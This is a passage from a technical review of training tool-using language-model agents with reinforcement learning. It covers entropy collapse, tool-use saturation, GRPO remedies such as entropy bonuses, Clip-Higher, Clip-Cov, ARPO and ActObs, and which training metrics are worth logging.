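These scores are good evidence that the training did not erase much knowledge, but weaker evidence about how the model behaves. The software for such tests usually compares the probabilities a model assigns to a few fixed answers, so the model does not have to write anything or decide whether to call a tool. A model that had stopped answering in text could still get the same scores.

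Another of their tests, which did require that decision, used ACEBench requests for which the available tools were irrelevant. The score rose from 74 to 92 after reinforcement learning, so training on tool calls had made the model better at recognising when its tools would not help. By contrast, Yin and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5 model invented tools much more often after training. The effect therefore depends on the model and its training.

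The K2 Team tested a different kind of retention by training separate copies of its model for five kinds of task and then merging their weights. Most of the gains survived. The main exception was a customer-service test in banking, where the score rose from 11.0% to 24.0% in the specialised copy but was 19.5% in the merged model. The merged model also improved on command-line tasks, from 37.8% to 46.1%, although no copy had trained specifically for them. The published comparison gives each copy's scores only in its own specialty, so readers can't tell from it whether, for example, a copy trained for office work became worse at recalling facts.

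### Long writing and conversation

None of these tests covers open-ended conversation or long text-only work, such as a detailed report or a proof of several pages. Losses may be more likely on these tasks than on short questions, because an agent that is always calling tools gets little practice at writing long answers without them.

There is also little evidence from agents with near-constant tool use. One exception is ReTool-32B, which still got about 95% of grade-school problems right when Zeng and colleagues took its tools away. It had clearly kept its ability to solve easy problems in text, but these problems take only a few steps.

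Researchers could learn more by saving copies of an agent as its tool-use rate climbs and testing each copy on long writing tasks and conversations without tools. If the later copies did worse, the researchers could retrain the last one on a small number of text examples. A quick recovery would suggest that the agent's abilities had only been suppressed. If recovery were as slow as learning from scratch, that would be the first good evidence that the abilities had been erased.

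## What keeps exploration alive during training, and at what cost?

Developers can keep an agent trying alternatives by changing the training loss, the way they sample rollouts, their response to a collapse, or the training before reinforcement learning. Each approach has raised entropy or scores in at least one experiment. But most preserve variety in general, and an agent can vary how it uses its tools and never test whether it would do better without them.

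GRPO needs this help because it has no mechanism for regulating entropy in either direction, as *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds $\beta H$ to the reward, where $\beta$ sets its size. Consider only the choice between a tool and text, with a tool-use rate $I$ and success rates $C$ with tools and $D$ without. Training then maximises

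$$IC + (1-I)D + \beta H(I)$$

If the success rates stay fixed, the tool-use rate settles where

$$\ln\frac{I}{1-I} = \frac{C-D}{\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.05 and rollouts with tools succeed 20 percentage points more often than those without, the agent ends up calling a tool 98% of the time. The rate is 60% with a gap of 2 points and above 99.99% with a gap of 50 points. With a fixed bonus, the agent therefore keeps using an alternative that is nearly as good, but almost never uses one that is much worse. That is reasonable unless text answers do badly only because the agent is no longer being trained on them.

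The gap also changes during training, so a bonus that suits one stage may not suit the next. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes this problem in five successive runs that each trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns.

| Run | Control on entropy | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
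| 2 | Large fixed bonus | Rose until the output was incoherent |
| 3 | Smaller fixed bonus | Never settled |
| 4 | Higher upper clipping bound | Collapsed later |
| 5 | Clip-Cov, which limits updates on selected tokens | Oscillated, then drifted from 0.73 to about 0.64 by step 750 |

In the first run, rollouts in the same group became alike and learning stalled, although nothing crashed. In the second, the agent could raise its reward by being uncertain about everything. Verma gives two accounts of the third run, one in which entropy began to collapse again and one in which it exploded more slowly. Both fit the conclusion that no constant bonus worked, but two failed settings are not enough to rule out every value between or below them.

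A bonus that adjusts itself avoids part of this problem. The one Kim and colleagues used switches off above a target entropy, so it stops rewarding randomness before the output becomes incoherent, but someone still has to choose the target.

### A higher upper clipping bound

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and clipping limits how far those updates can move a token's probability. Let $r$ be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The objective for a token with advantage $A$ is

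$$\min\big[\,rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\ 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\,\big]$$

With $\epsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.2$, GRPO stops reinforcing a successful token once its probability has grown by a fifth. A token at 60% can reach 72%, but a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. The bound therefore slows the growth of rare choices the most. Clip-Higher addresses this by raising $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ and leaving the lower bound unchanged.

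Suppose the marker that starts a text answer has a probability of 1%, and every batch raises it by the maximum the clipping bound allows. The probability then reaches 50% after about 21 batches with a bound of 0.2, 16 with 0.28 and 13 with 0.35. These figures assume that each batch contains successful text answers to reinforce, and Clip-Higher does not make the agent sample them.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* tested the idea on agents that solve problems with a Python interpreter. The gains were larger with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which was first trained to imitate 3,000 complete tool-use rollouts. With standard clipping, the agent's best scores were 54.7% on AIME 2024 and 40.9% on AIME 2025. With an upper clipping bound of 0.28 and a penalty for overlong responses, it reached 70.9% and 68.1% within 450 steps, and it matched the best standard-clipping scores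 after about 100.

The improvement can't be attributed to clipping alone, because the second recipe also added the length penalty, and the paper partly attributes the first recipe's weaker results to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. A second experiment is more informative because it changed only the upper bound. With the bound raised from 0.28 to 0.315, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached by step 60 the performance that had previously taken 100 steps. The stronger 4-billion-parameter agent improved faster at first with a bound of 0.35 than with 0.28, but later did worse.

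The paper concludes that entropy should stay in a middle range, and that weaker models need a looser bound than stronger ones. It does not give an entropy value that developers could use for other models, so they would have to find the range by trying several bounds, which means several training runs.

The agents in these experiments could also maintain healthy average entropy without weighing tools against text. Their reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 for each tool call up to a cap. This bonus steadily favoured writing a program over answering in text, but the agents could still explore many different programs.

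The recipe also failed to sustain tool use in Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model already trained to reason at length. The researchers applied the recipe without first showing the model examples of tool use. The model rarely called Python at the start, and its average number of calls fell to zero despite the bonus for calls. Training it to imitate tool-use rollouts beforehand solved this problem, but the resulting agent only matched the one built from an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

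### Limiting the tokens that drive the collapse

Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues' work on the covariance behind falling entropy, is more selective. For each token, it multiplies how far the token's probability is above average by how far its advantage is above average. A high product marks a token that is already likely and about to become more so. Clip-Cov ignores the update on a small fraction of these tokens and trains on the rest as usual. In Verma's fifth run, the fraction was 0.0002.

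That run kept the highest stable entropy of the five, but it is unclear how much its accuracy improved. Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per test, with a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Two later evaluations of the fifth run with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%. The fifth run still ranked first, but its reward also gave credit for good search behaviour when the answer was correct, so Clip-Cov may not be the only reason.

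In a comparison run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy rose and fell without a clear trend, so keeping entropy high did not guarantee steady progress.

### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

Many training recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new policy assigns probability to different outputs from the old one. For a choice between tool and text, a penalty of weight $\beta$ makes the tool-use rate settle where

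$$\frac{I}{1-I} = \frac{I_0}{1-I_0}\; e^{(C-D)/\beta}$$

where $I_0$ is the starting rate. An entropy bonus pulls the agent towards even odds, whereas a drift penalty pulls it towards its original habits. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 20-point advantage for tools, an agent that starts at 50% settles at 88%, and one that starts at 90% settles at about 98.5%. If imitation has already taught a model to call a tool almost every time, the penalty protects that habit.

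The evidence on drift penalties is mixed because they prevent both harmful and useful changes. A stronger penalty stabilised one of the database agents that Sun and Kazakov trained. But *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* found that pass@32 and average accuracy rose together under its looser recipes, while the recipe with tight clipping and a drift penalty suppressed exploration. The experiment changed both restrictions at once, so we can't tell which did more harm.

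Stabilizing training can also waste computing time by keeping an unproductive run going when it would otherwise have failed early. In Verma's runs with a coding agent built on Qwen3-14B, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps without any control, and the agent's outputs shrank to around four tokens. Adding Clip-Cov and a drift penalty kept training going. After several more changes, including a stronger drift penalty, the sixth version remained stable for 146 steps but did not learn to solve more tasks. Verma attributes this to tasks that were too hard for a model of that size.

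### Extra branches at uncertain steps

Developers can leave the loss alone and change which rollouts the agent produces. ARPO, the method from *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, spends part of the sampling budget on alternative continuations after tool calls. For a budget of $M$ rollouts per question, the procedure is:

1. Sample $N$ complete rollouts, and record the entropy of the first few tokens of each.
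2. After each tool result, let the model write a few tokens and measure how much their entropy has changed, $\Delta H_t$, from the opening tokens.
3. Calculate $P_t = \alpha + w\,\Delta H_t$, where $\alpha$ is a base value and $w$ is the weight on entropy. If $P_t$ exceeds a threshold, start several new continuations from that point.
4. Stop branching after $M-N$ extra paths. If the rollouts finish before reaching that number, fill the rest of the budget with complete rollouts.

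Branches share all the text before the split, and that text receives the average of their advantages. Each continuation receives its own advantage. If one continuation has an advantage of +0.8 and the other −1.0, the shared search before them receives −0.1. Training can therefore assign most of the credit or blame to what the agent did with the search results.

The table gives average scores over ten tests of mathematics and factual questions. DAPO includes Clip-Higher.

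| Model | GRPO | DAPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 50.4 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 51.1 | 50.4 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.5 | 54.8 | 58.3 |

ARPO also outscored GRPO on GAIA, a test that requires web research, by 38.8% to 32.0% with Qwen3-8B and by 43.7% to 36.9% with Qwen3-14B. Each gain corresponds to seven more correct answers out of 103. The consistency across models is more convincing than any single gain.

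ARPO needed about half as many tool calls as GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B. Its branches reuse the results of calls made before they split. This reduction applies to training and does not mean that the finished agent called tools half as often.

The method performed best with an entropy weight of 0.4 and worse at 1.0. With a budget of 16 rollouts, the best split was eight complete rollouts and eight for branches. Later methods were designed to allocate branches better. According to *AT$^2$PO* (2026), a successor called AEPO limits excessive branching, while AT$^2$PO arranges rollouts in a tree and expands the most uncertain points. Chen and colleagues add that AEPO is designed to preserve useful learning signals from uncertain decisions.

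ARPO can reduce exploration of the choice between calling a tool and answering in text. Every branch starts after a tool call, so no branch can be tool-free. If 99% of independent rollouts use a tool, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of including at least one that doesn't. If eight of the 16 are branches, the chance falls to 8%. ARPO also adds 0.1 to the reward for a correct answer that used both search and Python, which favours tool use further.

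Chen and colleagues' method addresses this choice directly by placing tool-free rollouts in every group. If text answers succeed 20 percentage points less often than tool rollouts, replacing one tool rollout in eight with a text answer lowers average success during training by 2.5 points. This loss need not continue after training. But an agent that has almost abandoned text would rarely write these rollouts itself, and Hao and colleagues found that adding such unfamiliar rollouts to GRPO groups did not prevent a collapse. It is probably safer to start including tool-free rollouts before the agent reaches saturation.

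### Going back after a collapse

Another option is to let training proceed normally and intervene only when exploration seems to have failed. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a research agent based on Qwen3.5-9B. The agent could search the web, read pages and inspect images, with up to 75 tool turns per task by the end of training. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1.

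Their rule compares moving averages of entropy, $\bar H$, and answer score, $\bar a$, at update $u$ with their values $w$ updates earlier. It detects a collapse when

$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

for several checks in a row. The thresholds $\delta_H$ and $\delta_a$ define a sharp fall in entropy and a flat score. The score leaves out the reward's small adjustments for behaviour such as repeated searches, so changes in those habits can't hide a plateau.

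Neither signal is enough alone, because each has harmless or unrelated causes.

| | Score still rising | Score flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Entropy falling sharply** | The agent is probably settling on better behaviour | The agent may have stopped exploring too early |
| **Entropy steady** | Learning continues | The tasks may be too hard, or the reward may give too little signal |

A rule based on entropy alone would interrupt an agent that was learning to write valid tool calls, and one based on the score alone would add randomness when the agent needed easier tasks. Requiring both low entropy and a flat score avoids these mistakes, but the rule can still wrongly flag an agent that has mastered its training tasks, because that agent also meets both conditions.

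After detecting a collapse, Tai and colleagues restored the model and the optimiser from an earlier checkpoint. They then raised the entropy bonus to 0.005 and cut the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. They did not use the stronger bonus from the start because the agent already explored a lot early in training, and extra pressure to explore could have interfered with learning from its first successes.

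The run resumed from step 20 recovered its entropy and achieved better validation scores than the original continuation. At step 25 it scored 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a test of visual web research, with up to 75 tool turns. With a limit of 50, the agent scored 35.7%, more than six points lower. If the original continuation was tested with a lower limit, part of the apparent gain came from the extra turns. The resumed run also changed both the bonus and the learning rate, so it is unclear which mattered more.

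Rolling back wastes a lot of time for agents like this one. Between steps 6 and 25, generating the rollouts for each step took 25 minutes on average, so discarding five steps loses about two hours of generation, plus the time spent on updates.

The rule could also miss tool saturation. An agent that has stopped giving text answers may keep improving its tool calls, so its score rises and the rule never triggers. Average entropy may also barely change.

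### Learning to predict what tools return

Differences in exploration can also begin before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, removed the usual mask on tool outputs while the model imitated example rollouts. Their method, ActObs, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\,\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{actions}} \ln p_i + \lambda \sum_{i\in\text{outputs}} \ln p_i}{N_{\text{actions}} + \lambda N_{\text{outputs}}}$$

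where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$, and $N$ counts tokens. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary imitation, and ActObs uses 1. To predict what a command will print, the model has to represent what the command does. The extra targets are already in the examples, so the method needs no more data or passes through the model.

The researchers fine-tuned 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 50,000 rollouts from a command-line terminal. They then restored the usual mask and trained the models with GRPO for 135 steps on other terminal tasks, rewarding only success. The table shows results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 command-line tasks, with 16 attempts at each task.

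| Model and imitation stage | pass@1, before → after GRPO | pass@16, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, actions only | 4.5% → 5.6% | 16.9% → 18.0% |
| 4B, actions and outputs | 4.4% → 7.2% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
| 8B, actions only | 9.2% → 12.3% | 24.7% → 23.6% |
| 8B, actions and outputs | 7.9% → 11.0% | 22.5% → 27.0% |

With the larger model, ActObs led by 3.4 points at pass@16 but trailed by 1.3 points at pass@1. It solved more kinds of task but was less reliable on a single attempt. Giving more weight to the outputs strengthened this trade-off, raising pass@8 and lowering pass@1. A developer may accept the lower pass@1 if they can run the agent many times and check the results, rather than depending on one attempt.

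The gain at pass@16 is 24 solved tasks instead of 21, so another training run could easily change it. Results on 225 code-editing tasks offer some further support. After GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter ActObs agent scored 13.9% at pass@1 on these tasks, compared with 9.7% for the agent that had imitated only actions.

The ActObs agent also had higher entropy after reinforcement learning, which raises the question of whether extra randomness alone could explain its wider coverage. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the sampling temperature $T$. If $z_j$ is the model's score for token $j$, its probability is

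$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

so a higher temperature spreads probability more evenly. Raising $T$ from 0.60 to 0.64 gave the action-only agent the same average entropy as the ActObs agent. Its results changed by at most 0.7 points at any number of attempts up to 16, and it solved no additional tasks.

This suggests that where the uncertainty lies matters more than how much there is in total. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities for every choice, including those where the model has good reason to be confident. The ActObs agent had about as little uncertainty as the other agent in the first few tokens of a command, but it kept more entropy in the later tokens, which specify arguments, options and file paths. In one task, the ActObs agent succeeded by trying different launch settings for a virtual machine until it found a memory configuration that worked.

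The temperature test changed only how the finished agent sampled its answers, so it does not rule out a benefit from greater randomness during training. But another comparison also suggests that entropy is not the full explanation. Adding the prediction of tool outputs to the reinforcement learning stage gave the 8-billion-parameter agents the highest final entropy, yet their pass@16 was 25.8% and 24.7%, below the 27.0% for ActObs with standard GRPO.

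ActObs may work by stopping the model from forgetting how its environment behaves. Early in fine-tuning, learning to write commands and learning to predict their results required similar changes to the weights, but within 20 steps those changes were almost unrelated. Models that learned only from actions then became worse at predicting terminal output than they had been before fine-tuning. The timing of the prediction training also mattered. Training first on outputs and then on actions gave the same amount of practice at prediction as ActObs, but pass@16 after GRPO was only 23.6% for the larger model.

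All these tasks require commands, so the experiment shows how to preserve variety in what an agent does with its tool, but offers no evidence about how to preserve the option of answering in text.

The choice of training tasks can also help sustain exploration. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* compared training on 30,000 problems from mathematics, science and programming with training on 17,000 mathematics problems. The mixed set kept entropy higher, and the agent passed 50% on AIME 2025 in 150 steps instead of 220. The two sets may also have differed in difficulty. This matters because the Qwen2.5 agent hardly improved until the researchers removed problems it always or never solved and matched the rest to its ability.

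### Does higher entropy lead to a better agent?

*Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (Shen, 2026) gives reason to doubt that entropy is worth pursuing for its own sake. Shen trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without tools, on geometry problems with diagrams. Before GRPO, one version learned by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a larger model supplies target probabilities for each token. Two other versions learned to imitate the larger model's correct solutions, using different recipes.

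| Training before GRPO | Entropy during GRPO | pass@16, before → after GRPO | Best validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 0.10–0.16 early, 0.07–0.11 late | 74.4% → 73.4% | 53.6% |
| Imitation, first recipe | 0.015–0.04 | 69.2% → 72.4% | 53.8% |
| Imitation, second recipe | 0.015–0.04 | 72.4% → 73.5% | 53.1% |

The distilled version began reinforcement learning with roughly five to eight times the entropy of the other two and still had more late in training. It also began with the highest pass@16, but that difference almost disappeared, and all three finished with nearly the same accuracy. The two low-entropy versions improved at pass@16, so starting with little entropy did not prevent them from solving more problems.

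This challenge has several limits. Distillation used all 2,101 training problems, while imitation used only the 807 that the larger model had solved, so the methods differed in more than entropy. Shen did not repeat the training runs, and the geometry test may leave too little room for improvement to separate the methods. Most importantly, Shen's model had no tools, so it could not gather new information. Kim and colleagues found that entropy control helped their agent only when it had its zoom tool, so exploration may help more when different actions produce different evidence.

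Still, the result is a reason not to judge a remedy by its entropy curve alone. Entropy doesn't distinguish random wording from useful alternatives, so a remedy also has to improve performance on new tasks or increase the range of tasks the agent can solve.

### What to log

Average entropy can't show whether an agent still chooses between a tool and text. Developers can measure this by counting how often the agent picks each one in rollouts they already have, and by running an occasional test.

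| Measurement | How to calculate it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use rate by type of question | Share of rollouts with a call, split by whether the starting model could answer without tools | Whether the agent calls tools selectively |
| Mixing within groups | $\dfrac{k(G-k)}{G(G-1)}$ for each question, where $k$ of $G$ rollouts call a tool | Whether training still compares tools with text |
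| Success of each branch | Accuracy with and without calls, using only questions where both occur, with the number of rollouts | Which option training currently favours |
| Entropy by position | Separate averages for reasoning, the marker that opens a call, the arguments, and text after tool outputs | Where certainty is increasing |
| Variety of calls | Number of distinct tools and arguments across rollouts for the same question | Whether frequent calls are merely repetitive |
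| Tool-off accuracy | Score on a fixed set of questions without tools | How well the agent would do in text |
| pass@1 and pass@k | Repeated attempts at the same held-out tasks | Whether reliability is improving at the expense of coverage |

The mixing measure is the most important one for detecting saturation. Its average value is $I(1-I)$, which also governs how fast the tool-use rate on a question can change. An agent that always calls a tool on half the questions and never on the rest scores 0, while one that chooses between tools and text with equal probability on every question scores 0.25. Only the second agent still lets GRPO compare tool use and text directly on the same question.

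The software has to calculate this score from complete rollouts that start independently. Including branches that start after a tool call would overstate the agent's reliance on tools, and including forced text answers would understate it.

Logging individual rollouts helps explain a change in these averages. Verma recommends recording each query, the documents it returned, the number of turns, whether the answer used the evidence, and how the attempt failed. In a series of failed search runs, turns per rollout rose sharply about 15 training steps before reward fell. Verma therefore treats a rise to 1.5 times the usual number of turns as a warning, though this threshold comes from one kind of agent and would need adjusting for others. A drop in mutual information between tasks and reasoning can be another sign of trouble, since it suggests that the agent's reasoning depends less on the task.

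Of the items in the table, only the tool-off test and repeated attempts at held-out tasks need extra rollouts. With 500 questions, the tool-off test has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. In a run with 2,560 rollouts per update, doing this test every ten updates would add only about 2% more rollouts.
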